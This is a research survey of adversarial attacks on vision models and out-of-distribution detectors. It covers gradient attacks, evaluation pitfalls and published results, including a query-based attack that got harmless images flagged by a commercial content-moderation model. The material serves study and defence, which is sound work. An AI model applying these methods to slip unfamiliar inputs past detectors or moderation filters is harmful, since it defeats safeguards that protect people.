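# Adversarial examples beyond image classification: out-of-distribution detectors and modern vision systems

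## Adversarial examples for outputs other than class labels

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, usually by a small amount, so that a machine-learning model's output becomes wrong while the input's meaning to a person stays the same. The effect became widely known through image classifiers, which give each picture one label from a fixed list. It also occurs in models that outline objects, estimate distances, flag unfamiliar inputs or describe pictures in words. Larger models, or training methods designed to prevent it, might by now have removed the weakness. The evidence for judging this ranges from attacks with full access to a model to trials with printed patterns in front of a real camera.

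The term "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label they had chosen. AlexNet, an early deep network for photographs, labeled every picture in a random sample "ostrich" after changes that a viewer could hardly see. On MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, changes with an average distortion of 0.058, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, caused 100% error in one network. Gaussian noise of size 0.1 caused no errors in the same network. Some of the altered digits also caused errors in networks that were not used to create them. Examples computed on one two-layer network produced errors 20.3% of the time in a smaller one.

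### The attack as an optimisation problem

Most later work turns that search round. It fixes the size of the change and looks for the most harmful change of that size. Write $x$ for the image, as a list of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, and $\delta$ for the change. The attacker tries to solve

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(x+\delta)\quad\text{such that}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon,\quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^d .$$

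The norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute entry of $\delta$, and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each value by at most 8. The loss $L$ is any number that rises as the output gets worse.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used the usual loss for a classifier, cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The label enters the problem only through the loss $L$, so an attacker can target other outputs by changing $L$. If a system computes a single score for each image, the score can serve as the loss. Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, followed the gradient of a score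 that measures how unfamiliar an image is, without using a class label. For an image encoder, a network that turns an image into vectors which other components use, the loss can be the distance between the vectors before and after the change. For a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, the loss can be the probability of a sentence chosen by the attacker, calculated by multiplying the probabilities of its successive words.

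Attacks on segmentation maps and detected boxes need to sum a loss over many outputs. In *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017) gave every pixel of a segmentation map a wrong target class, then minimized the sum over all pixels of the correct class's score minus the target class's score. This spoils the whole map. Object detection was harder to attack because the detector proposes candidate boxes before classifying them, and a perturbed image produces new candidates that the network may classify correctly. Xie and colleagues therefore attacked about 3,000 candidates per image instead of about 300, so that nearly any new box would be close to one the network already misclassified.

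### One step, many steps

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a very cheap approximate solution. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ is a list with one entry per input value, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises when that value rises. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) reads off the sign of every entry and moves every value by the full budget in that direction:

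$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x)\big).$$

A budget of 0.007 was enough to change the label that GoogLeNet, a classifier of photographs, gave to a picture.

The gradient holds exactly only at the starting point, so a single long step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x_t)\big)\Big).$$

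The projection $\Pi$ clips every value to within $\varepsilon$ of the original image and to the range from 0 to 1. With a budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, a value that starts at its original setting can reach its limit in four steps, after which further steps only move values whose gradient has changed sign along the way. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this to suggest that no method relying on gradients alone would do much better. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which combines two versions of PGD that set their own step size with two other kinds of attack, FAB and Square Attack, and proposed it as the minimum test for any new defence.

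### Why tiny changes add up

For a small change, calculus gives a good estimate of what happens to the loss, or to any other number that the model computes smoothly from the image:

$$L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\sum_{i=1}^{d} g_i\,\delta_i ,$$

where $g_i$ is the $i$-th entry of the gradient. Suppose that all entries have the same size $g$, some positive and some negative. FGSM matches the sign of each $\delta_i$ to the sign of $g_i$, so every term of the sum is $+\varepsilon g$ and the total is $\varepsilon g d$. Noise that moves every value by the same amount $\varepsilon$, but in random directions, produces terms that mostly cancel. Its total is typically about $\varepsilon g\sqrt d$. The aligned change therefore has $\sqrt d$ times the effect.

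The model that Fort attacked takes colour images of 384 by 384 pixels, which have 384 × 384 × 3 = 442,368 values. At a budget of 1/255, which nobody would notice, the aligned change moves the score by about 1,735$g$ and random-sign noise moves it by about 2.6$g$. The ratio is about 665, the square root of the number of values. In real networks the gradient entries differ in size, which lowers the ratio. If only one value in a hundred mattered, and those mattered equally, the ratio would be about 67. The calculation does not depend on the output being a class.

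Xie and colleagues tested whether their attack depended on the perturbations' alignment with the gradient or only on their size. The attack cut one segmentation network's mean overlap with the correct regions from 65.49% to 4.09%. When they shuffled the entries of the same perturbations, which kept their sizes but destroyed the alignment, the overlap was 65.47%. An object detector's score fell from 69.14% to 5.92% under the attack but was 68.68% with shuffled perturbations.

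Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a related result for Euclidean distance. If the boundary between two classes is nearly flat, a change in a random direction must be about $\sqrt d$ times as long as the shortest change that crosses it, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. If an attacker can only make changes within a random $m$-dimensional subspace, the factor becomes $\sqrt{d/m}$, so an attacker restricted to 1% of the dimensions needs a change only about ten times as long as the shortest one.

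The factor of 665 is only the ratio between the effects of two changes, and both effects would be negligible in a model with a small enough $g$. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the aligned effect grows in proportion to the number of inputs, $d$. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) corrected this in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. The standard method for setting a network's initial weights makes them smaller as $d$ increases, roughly as $1/\sqrt d$, so the aligned effect grows as $\varepsilon\sqrt d$. They proved this at the start of training for most common architectures. In their experiments, the dependence on $d$ remained after ordinary training but weakened when they strongly penalised large gradients. Networks of this type therefore have this weakness by default, though training can apparently reduce it.

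*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks (2019)* reports that an image and its FGSM version lie on different linear pieces of the network's function, with more bends along the FGSM direction than along a random one. It concludes that this refutes the basic assumption of the linear explanation. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, however, found that first-order predictions closely matched measured damage. Both findings can hold if the gradient changes little from one piece to the next. PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, so it does not need the network to be linear along the whole path.

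### Who attacks, and with what

A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and may do. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) insist on one because claims of robustness can't be tested without it. They acknowledge that real attackers have no reason to limit themselves to small changes, and that a model that withstands such changes may still fail when an image is rotated or a sticker is added. But they argue that a model that fails under tiny changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones.

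A white-box attack uses the model's own weights and gradients. Tests of defences make white-box access their standard assumption, following the principle from cryptography that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. An attacker without the weights can attempt a transfer attack by computing the perturbation on a surrogate model whose weights are available, then trying it on the target.

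A targeted attack succeeds only if it produces one chosen wrong output, while an untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any error. Targeted attacks are harder, so Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, note that papers proposing attacks tend to report targeted results, while papers proposing defences tend to test against untargeted attacks. The attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the attack reaches its goal, depends on which goal each study chooses. A 40% success rate at producing one specific false sentence can be a stronger result than a 90% rate at causing any error.

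A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that causes errors on many images, whereas the attacks described so far need a new calculation for each image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, built such patterns by going through 10,000 training photographs. Whenever the current pattern did not change a photograph's label, they added the smallest extra change that would push that photograph over a class boundary. The patterns changed no colour value by more than 10 out of 255, but they changed the labels of 78% to 94% of new images, depending on the network. The pattern built for VGG-19 also changed more than half of the labels in each of the five other networks they tried. An attacker who has such a pattern needs no access to the target network and no computation at the moment of use.

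*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security (2018)* defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker builds after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of it. If the defence then changes, the attack has to change too.

### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training is the main defence. Goodfellow and colleagues made it practical by mixing FGSM examples into the training of a digit classifier. Its error on FGSM inputs fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they trained on random noise of the same size instead, the error stayed at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise, which fits the cancellation argument. Mądry and colleagues stated the general aim as

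$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $y$ for the correct answer. The inner maximum is the attack from before. In practice the trainer runs PGD against the current weights on each batch of images, updates the weights on the perturbed images, and repeats. This costs many times as much computation as ordinary training, and Mądry and colleagues found that it also calls for larger networks.

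Robust accuracy is accuracy on inputs attacked within a stated perturbation budget. The best network in one study reached 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, against the strongest attacks tried, and later methods have raised that figure. Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true value, since a stronger attack within the same budget could lower it. For segmentation maps, bounding boxes or depth, researchers likewise report the task's usual measure on attacked images.

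### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means deciding whether an input belongs to the kind of data a model was trained on (in-distribution). Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, give the example of a self-driving car, which should alert the driver and hand over control when it meets a scene unlike anything in its training. A classifier has no built-in way to flag such inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%.

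A detector computes an OOD score for each input and compares it with a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel used the classifier's highest class probability as the score. This works better than the classifier's 91% confidence on noise suggests, because real digits usually get even higher confidence. Detection depends on this ranking, which AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures without fixing a threshold. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random in-distribution input as more familiar than a random OOD input; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their detector scored 0.90 at separating digits from noise. Researchers still use AUROC; *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models (2026)* reports it along with the share of OOD inputs that a detector wrongly accepts when its threshold accepts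 95% of in-distribution inputs.

CLIP, a model that compares images with text, was trained on such a wide range of both that almost nothing is foreign to its training data. As Miyai and colleagues explain, detectors built on CLIP now treat an image as "unfamiliar" if it falls outside a list of classes that the user names.

An attacker can push a detector's score in either direction, hiding out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs or raising false alarms about in-distribution ones. AUROC can then drop below 0.5, meaning the detector ranks pairs of in-distribution and OOD inputs wrongly more often than correctly. A fair test requires an end-to-end attack, which targets the score that the detector compares with its threshold. In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) criticise earlier defences that were tested only with attacks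 on the underlying classifier. A perturbation that changes the predicted class may not change the OOD score much, so withstanding it is weak evidence that the detector is robust.

### What a test can establish

A successful white-box attack shows that a weakness exists, because anyone can check the altered image, but it doesn't show whether an attacker without the model's weights could find that image. A successful transfer attack shows that an attacker can exploit the weakness without the weights. In physical tests, the attacker can print a pattern but cannot set the camera's pixels, and the pattern has to survive changes in distance, angle and light. If the pattern also comes from a surrogate model, success shows that an attacker can exploit the weakness through a camera without the weights. A failed transfer or physical attack is much less informative. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and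 colleagues kept 64% accuracy under transfer attacks and 46% under white-box ones, so transfer results alone would have overstated its robustness.

Only a certificate shows that adversarial examples are absent. It is a mathematical guarantee that no perturbation within a stated budget can move an output beyond a bound, and it does not cover larger budgets or other kinds of change.

A failed attack, by contrast, is weak evidence of robustness. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal because the defender has to show that no attack works, but can only try some. Random trials don't solve this, since a million of them would have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a fault that occurs once in a billion cases. An attack can also fail on a model that isn't robust. Croce and Hein describe a model whose raw outputs were so large that the computer rounded the gradient to zero almost everywhere,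 so PGD had no gradient to follow. Dividing the outputs by a constant made the attack work again without changing any of the model's decisions. When they ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points.

Even attacks tailored to a specific defence can miss its weaknesses. Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they took from leading conferences, although the inventors of nearly all of them had tested their own with adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and they concluded that adaptive testing cannot be automated, which is a reason not to treat a good AutoAttack result as final. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations (2022)* offers a partial check, which is to run the same attack on a copy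 of the defence with an adversarial example planted in it. If the attack misses the planted example, there is no reason to trust its failure on the original. Finding the example is only a minimum test, because the attack may still miss others.

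## Direct attacks on out-of-distribution detectors

An attacker who has a model's weights can calculate how each pixel affects its out-of-distribution (OOD) score, then change the pixels to raise or lower that score. The formula for the score affects how far a small change to the image moves it.

### Four scores and their gradients

In the formulas below, a higher score means that the detector treats an image as more familiar, that is, as in-distribution. The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel used. If a classifier gives class $k$ the probability $p_k(x)$, the score is

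$$s_{\mathrm{MSP}}(x)=\max_k\,p_k(x).$$

The Mahalanobis score uses the feature vector $z=f(x)$, which the network computes just before its classification layer. Whoever sets up the detector averages the feature vectors of the training images in each class, which gives each class a centre $\mu_k$, and computes one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for the spread around the centres. Then

$$\mathrm{MD}_k(z)=(z-\mu_k)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_k),\qquad s_{\mathrm{MD}}(x)=-\min_k \mathrm{MD}_k(z).$$

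The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives more weight to deviations in directions where familiar images vary little. An image gets a low score if it lies far from every centre.

The relative Mahalanobis score subtracts a background distance:

$$s_{\mathrm{RMD}}(x)=-\min_k\big[\mathrm{MD}_k(z)-\mathrm{MD}_0(z)\big].$$

Here $\mathrm{MD}_0$ is the distance to a single centre $\mu_0$ for the whole training set, using a covariance matrix $\Sigma_0$ computed without class labels. An image that is unusual in a way unrelated to any class also lies far from $\mu_0$, so subtracting $\mathrm{MD}_0$ removes that part of the distance.

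CLIP needs no class centres, because it measures how well an image matches a text. The user lists in-words $u_i$ for the familiar classes and out-words $v_j$ for the unfamiliar ones. If $c(x,w)$ is the similarity between image $x$ and word $w$, the score is

$$s_{\mathrm{CLIP}}(x)=\max_i c(x,u_i)-\max_j c(x,v_j).$$

A computer can differentiate all four scores with respect to the pixels, so an attacker can run FGSM or PGD with the score in place of the loss. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, write the attacker's two options as

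$$\delta_{\text{familiar}}=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}s(x+\delta),\qquad \delta_{\text{unfamiliar}}=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}s(x+\delta).$$

Lowering the score of a familiar image causes a false alarm, and raising the score of an unfamiliar image hides it.

The direction in which an attack moves the image's feature vector $z$ also depends on the score's formula. For the Mahalanobis score, the gradient with respect to $z$ is $-2\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_k)$, where $\mu_k$ is the nearest centre. Following this gradient moves $z$ closer to that centre, and going against it moves $z$ farther away. With the softmax score, an attacker who wants to hide an unfamiliar image can raise the score of whichever class already leads, because high confidence in any class makes the image appear familiar to the detector.

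### Fort's test with a budget of 1/255

Fort attacked all four scores on the task of telling CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, from CIFAR-10. The two sets differ only in what the photographs depict, and telling them apart was hard until large pretrained models arrived. People reach an AUROC of about 0.96, and the detector with the Mahalanobis score reached 0.9798 without an attack.

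The three scores other than CLIP's used ViT-L/16, a large vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. Fort took 128 CIFAR-10 images, which the detector should flag as out-of-distribution, and altered them in 30 steps of 0.0003, following the sign of the score's gradient. The AUROC compares the attacked images with unaltered CIFAR-100 test images when the largest change to any pixel value is 1/255.

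| Score | AUROC before attack | AUROC at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.9428 | 0.2748 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.9798 | 0.4133 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.9711 | 0.7184 |
| CLIP, in-words against out-words | 0.9468 | below 0.10 |

Three of the four detectors therefore ranked an attacked image as more familiar than a genuine CIFAR-100 image more than half the time. In one example, the attack reduced the Mahalanobis distance of an airplane picture from about 2,800, which is typical of CIFAR-10, to about 600, which is well within the range of CIFAR-100.

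CLIP did worst, although it was trained on by far the widest range of images. This may be partly due to the form of its score. The attacker benefits from raising the image's similarity to an in-distribution label and from lowering its similarity to an out-of-distribution label, and a single shift of the image's vector can do both.

The relative score held up best, perhaps because it leaves an attacker fewer useful directions in which to move $z$. The matrix $\Sigma_0$ equals $\Sigma$ plus the spread of the class centres around $\mu_0$. In coordinates that turn $\Sigma$ into the identity matrix, 100 centres can differ along at most 99 directions. Moving $z$ along any other direction changes $\mathrm{MD}_k$ and $\mathrm{MD}_0$ by the same amount, which changes the plain Mahalanobis score but not the relative score. Fort did not test this explanation, and the advantage was much smaller on an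 easier task, telling CIFAR-100 from photographs of house numbers (SVHN). There the plain score fell from 0.9940 to 0.3447 and the relative score from 0.9719 to 0.4322.

Averaging the scores of two detectors also helped. Fort combined ViT-L/16 with a hybrid of a convolutional network and a transformer, both at a resolution of 224 by 224, and attacked the average itself. With the Mahalanobis score, the two models fell to 0.5614 and 0.5494 separately but to 0.6867 together. With the relative score they fell to 0.6982 and 0.6853 separately and to 0.7864 together. The best combination still lost 0.19 of its AUROC to a change that nobody would see. (Fort's table prints this last loss as 9.05 percentage points, but the AUROC values beside it give 19.05.)

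The size of the image mattered more than either remedy. CIFAR images have 32 by 32 pixels, and the main attack altered them after enlargement to 384 by 384. Fort also tried altering the small originals, which gives the attacker control of 3,072 values instead of 442,368. The same budget then lowered the Mahalanobis score only to 0.9311 and the relative score to 0.9013, so the relative score lost its advantage. An attacker who can submit only small images would therefore be much less effective than the results in the table, but ordinary cameras produce large images.

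With 128 attacked images, the standard error of an AUROC is at most about 0.044, so chance cannot explain falls of 0.25 to 0.85. Chance could explain a larger share of the ensemble's 0.09 gain with the relative score. The detectors are probably more vulnerable than these results show, because the attack was fairly weak. Fort recorded the scores when some pixel reached the budget, after about 13 steps of 0.0003, whereas PGD would have kept searching within the budget. A more serious gap is that Fort calculated AUROC only for attacks on unfamiliar images. The only evidence for attacks on familiar images is one photograph of a crab, whose distance rose from about 1,000 to about 2,800.

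### Attacking one side or both

To see how AUROC responds to each direction of attack, suppose that five familiar images score 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5, and five unfamiliar ones score 6, 4, 3, 2 and 1. There are 25 pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar image. A pair counts as 1 if the familiar image scores higher and as 0.5 if the two tie. The total is 23.5, so the AUROC is 23.5/25 = 0.94.

| Attack | Familiar scores | Unfamiliar scores | AUROC |
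|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9, 8, 7, 6, 5 | 6, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.94 |
| Unfamiliar scores raised by 4 | 9, 8, 7, 6, 5 | 10, 8, 7, 6, 5 | 0.48 |
| Familiar scores also lowered by 4 | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 10, 8, 7, 6, 5 | 0.02 |

AUROC depends only on how the detector's scores for in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs compare with each other. Raising one group's scores by 4 and lowering the other's by 4 has the same effect as moving one group's scores by 8, which is why Azizmalayeri and colleagues say that attacking both groups effectively doubles the perturbation budget.

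A detector can also fail completely when its AUROC is near 0.5. Suppose the detector accepts every score of 5 or more. Before the attack, it accepts all the familiar images and one of the five unfamiliar ones. After the attacker raises the unfamiliar scores, it accepts all five, although the AUROC of 0.48 is about what random guessing would give. An attacker who wants to hide an unfamiliar image needs only this one-sided attack, because the threshold doesn't move. The two-sided figure applies when someone has altered every input, so it is best read as a worst case.

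Azizmalayeri and colleagues measured each case with a budget of 8/255, eight times Fort's, and ten steps of PGD. They used CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and averaged the results over eight unfamiliar sets, including handwritten digits, birds, flowers and street scenes. None of the detectors below had any defence. OpenMax recalibrates the classifier's outputs with a statistical model of each class. OpenGAN trains a network to tell real data from a generator's output, using either features or pixels.

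| Detector | No attack | Familiar attacked | Unfamiliar attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, softmax | 0.975 | 0.448 | 0.172 | 0.002 |
| ViT, Mahalanobis | 0.995 | 0.136 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
| ViT, relative Mahalanobis | 0.951 | 0.427 | 0.446 | 0.025 |
| ViT, OpenMax | 0.984 | 0.346 | 0.291 | 0.004 |
| OpenGAN on features | 0.971 | 0.473 | 0.425 | 0.266 |
| OpenGAN on pixels | 0.818 | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.000 |

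ViT with the Mahalanobis score was the best detector without an attack, but its AUROC fell to 0.000 when both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images were attacked, meaning that it ranked almost every pair wrongly. The relative Mahalanobis score's advantage in Fort's test did not carry over to the larger perturbation budget. OpenGAN on features retained the highest AUROC, 0.266, but Azizmalayeri and colleagues followed its inventors' instructions and ran it in training mode, where an image's score depends on the other images in its batch.

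Attacks on unfamiliar images did more harm to the softmax score, and attacks on familiar images did more harm to the Mahalanobis score. This is consistent with the formulas. A softmax attack can make an unfamiliar image look familiar by raising the probability of any one class, but to make a familiar image look unfamiliar it has to spread the probability over many classes. A Mahalanobis distance can grow without limit in almost any direction, but shrinking it requires moving close to a particular class centre.

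Newer scores do no better. Stoica and colleagues attacked five undefended scores to compare them with ROSS, their own defence. They ran 40 steps of PGD against ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set. Besides the softmax score, they tested four others. The energy score combines the evidence for all classes instead of keeping only the largest probability. GEN is a generalised measure of how spread out the probabilities are. ODIN rescales the classifier's outputs and slightly changes each input to raise the classifier's confidence, which usually rises more for familiar images. fDBD estimates how far an image lies from the boundaries between classes. In each table cell, the first number is the AUROC when the attack lowers the scores of familiar images, and the second is the AUROC when it raises the scores of unfamiliar ones.

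| Score | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.684 / 0.578 | 0.487 / 0.251 | 0.279 / 0.038 |
| Energy | 0.723 / 0.552 | 0.512 / 0.229 | 0.208 / 0.032 |
| GEN | 0.720 / 0.569 | 0.524 / 0.241 | 0.260 / 0.035 |
| ODIN | 0.691 / 0.526 | 0.504 / 0.259 | 0.248 / 0.056 |
| fDBD | 0.762 / 0.695 | 0.589 / 0.435 | 0.355 / 0.179 |

At 8/255, all five detectors do worse than guessing, even though the attacker perturbs only the unfamiliar images. AUROC is higher at 2/255, but a detector can still miss most attacked images at a fixed threshold. The softmax detector had an AUROC of 0.578 at 2/255, yet at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, it let through 92.59% of the attacked unfamiliar ones. At 8/255 it let through 99.99%.

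For every score on this network, hiding unfamiliar images was easier than causing false alarms, but this is not a general rule. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set and a budget of 8/255, the energy score fell to 0.021 when the attack lowered familiar scores and to 0.052 when it raised unfamiliar ones. A test in one direction is therefore weak evidence of how a detector will perform in the other.

### Attacks that start from unfamiliar images

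The attacks so far target only the detector's score. *Better the Devil you Know* (Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2019) considers an attacker who wants an image that belongs to none of the classifier's classes to be accepted as a chosen class with high confidence. If the image is unaltered, the attacker can't choose its label, and the classifier's low confidence tends to give it away. A perturbation can both produce the chosen label and raise the confidence, so a detector that relies on confidence then accepts the image without a separate attack.

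They tested this on classifiers for CIFAR-10 with two detectors, both set to accept 95% of familiar images. One was ODIN, which caught more than 78% of unaltered images from each unfamiliar set. The other was a classifier trained partly on artificial images near the edge of the familiar data, to keep its confidence low on anything unfamiliar. The table gives the share of attacked images that each detector missed.

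| Starting images | ODIN, 8/255 | ODIN, 16/255 | Calibrated classifier, 8/255 | Calibrated classifier, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 68.8% | 97.4% | 46.4% | 47.5% |
| VOC12 photographs | 74.4% | 97.4% | 47.1% | 47.2% |
| Photographs from the internet | 81.6% | 98.7% | 42.5% | 45.4% |
| MNIST digits | 72.6% | 99.8% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 0% | 4.2% | 20.9% | 21.9% |

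The calibrated classifier looks more robust, but the attack may have been too weak to test it. Doubling the perturbation budget barely changed the classifier's miss rate, and even removing the limit did not bring the rate near 100%. With no limit, an attacker could replace the image with a familiar one, so the attack must have missed solutions that exist. Sehwag and colleagues suspect that the model's gradients carried too little information to guide the search. ODIN's success with Gaussian noise is no more reliable, because with a different underlying classifier it missed close to 100% of attacked noise images.

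Attacks from the same starting points were also more successful against adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist changes only to familiar images. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, attacks with a budget of 8/255 produced the attacker's chosen class for 22.9% of CIFAR-10 images, 54.9% of VOC12 photographs and 87.9% of Gaussian noise images. The gap was even larger for a digit classifier trained to have a mathematical guarantee of robustness. At a budget of 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, the attack succeeded for 0.6% of digits and 72.1% of ImageNet photographs. The guarantee covered only inputs close to digits, so it did not apply to attacks that started from photographs.

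Sehwag and colleagues also attacked Clarifai's commercial content-moderation model without access to its weights. They estimated gradients from the confidence values it returned, using an average of about 3,000 queries per attack. They started with 30 images of digits, clothing and random noise, all of which the model initially classified as safe. They got every image classified as suggestive, explicit, gory and drug-related in turn, with a mean confidence of 0.7. Many such images could keep human moderators busy with harmless content. In a separate test, they printed altered signs that were not traffic signs, and a traffic-sign classifier classified them as the intended traffic sign 95.2% of the time. That attack did not limit the size of the change inside the altered area.

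### Detectors built on CLIP

Fort's CLIP result came from one score on one pair of datasets. In *RODEO*, Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2025) compared their own adversarially trained detector with several others under attack, including EXOE and PLP, which use CLIP as their backbone. Their detector beat existing methods by up to 50% in AUROC, but that is its largest lead over any compared method, so it doesn't show how far the two CLIP-based detectors fell.

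Current detectors have refined the comparison with words. *NegRefine* (2025) describes two of them. MCM needs only the names of the familiar classes. It passes the similarities through a softmax and keeps the largest value:

$$s_{\mathrm{MCM}}(x)=\max_i \frac{\exp\big(c(x,u_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(c(x,u_j)/\tau\big)},$$

where the temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the score favours the best match. NegLabel brings back the out-words but collects them automatically, by searching the dictionary database WordNet for labels unlike the familiar classes. The score then depends on an image's similarity to both lists.

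An attacker can still use gradients after either change, because the pixels determine an image vector, the vector determines the similarities, and every step is differentiable. NegLabel's many out-words might make it harder to hide an image, since the attacker has to keep it away from all of them, but they might also make it easier to cause false alarms, since a match with any one of them could lower the score. Fort's result makes it likely that both detectors are vulnerable, but measuring how vulnerable they are would require a direct attack.

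### Whether an attacked familiar image is still familiar

If an attacker alters a photograph of a cat and a detector flags it as unfamiliar, Azizmalayeri and colleagues would count this as an error because the picture still shows a cat. Other researchers would count it as a success because the classifier may now label the cat a dog, and someone should be alerted. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024) names the two aims separately. Robust OOD detection means telling in-distribution from OOD inputs even after someone has manipulated them, and unified robustness means using one approach to protect a network against both adversarial and OOD inputs.

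Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) took the second view in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-Hoc OOD Detectors*. They tested whether 16 detectors that work on a finished classifier without retraining it would flag images altered to fool only the classifier. On ResNet-50, a larger convolutional network trained on ImageNet, PGD with a budget of 4/255 changed the label of 99.97% of images. Twelve of the 16 detectors then had an AUROC below 0.06, meaning that they almost always scored the altered images as more familiar than ordinary photographs.

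The likely reason is that PGD keeps increasing the classifier's loss after the label has changed, so the classifier assigns a wrong label with very high confidence. The DeepFool attack stops as soon as the image crosses the boundary between two classes, which leaves the classifier much less confident. The softmax detector scored 0.608 against DeepFool and 0.041 against PGD.

The Mahalanobis detector did exceptionally well against PGD, with an AUROC of 0.9995, but fell to 0.529 against FGSM and 0.492 against DeepFool, which is about the same as guessing. Its relative version reached 0.952 against PGD. None of these attacks was designed to avoid detection. Azizmalayeri and colleagues compared the two kinds of attack on OSAD, an earlier defence, and found that its detection AUROC was 0.813 under an attack on the classifier and 0.544 under an attack on the detection score. A detector that flags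 the side effects of a classifier attack may fail once the attacker also optimizes against the detector.

A detector that reacts strongly to altered familiar images will tend to do well under a definition that requires it to flag those images, and badly under one that requires it to accept them. The Mahalanobis score is very sensitive to such alterations. This sensitivity gave it the best result of the 16 detectors against PGD in one study. In the other study, the attack exploited the sensitivity to cause false alarms, and the score's AUROC was 0.136. The studies used different networks and attacks, so the two results are not exactly comparable.

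Lorenz and colleagues do not fully settle the matter. By their definition, an image stays in-distribution if a change preserves its meaning, so an altered cat photograph is still in-distribution. Yet in their experiment, they count a detector as correct when it flags such an image. They try to reconcile the two by adding that an attack shifts the regions of the image on which the classifier's decision depends, which a heatmap can show. But DeepFool changed the classifier's label for every image in their tests and often left the heatmap nearly the same, which weakens this criterion.

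The definition based on meaning is more consistent for a detector whose stated job is to recognise unfamiliar content. A detector that guards a classifier against mistakes has good reason to flag altered images too, but whoever tests it should then state that these images count as out-of-distribution. Attacks that make a detector miss unfamiliar images expose errors under either definition, because the detector should flag those images in both cases. This applies to all of Fort's AUROC figures, the miss rates from Sehwag and colleagues, and the half of the results from Stoica and colleagues in which the attack raises the score.

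More recent work still tests detectors on altered familiar images. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) builds a detector from an energy score, an estimate of how close the image lies to a class boundary, and a check on whether flipping or cropping the image changes the classifier's answer. Against attacks on the classifier, it had a better average AUROC than 15 existing detectors on each of four ImageNet models. Gursoy and Mansard state that these attacks did not adapt to the detector, so the result does not show how well the combined score would withstand an attacker who follows its gradient.

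## Defences and guarantees for out-of-distribution detectors

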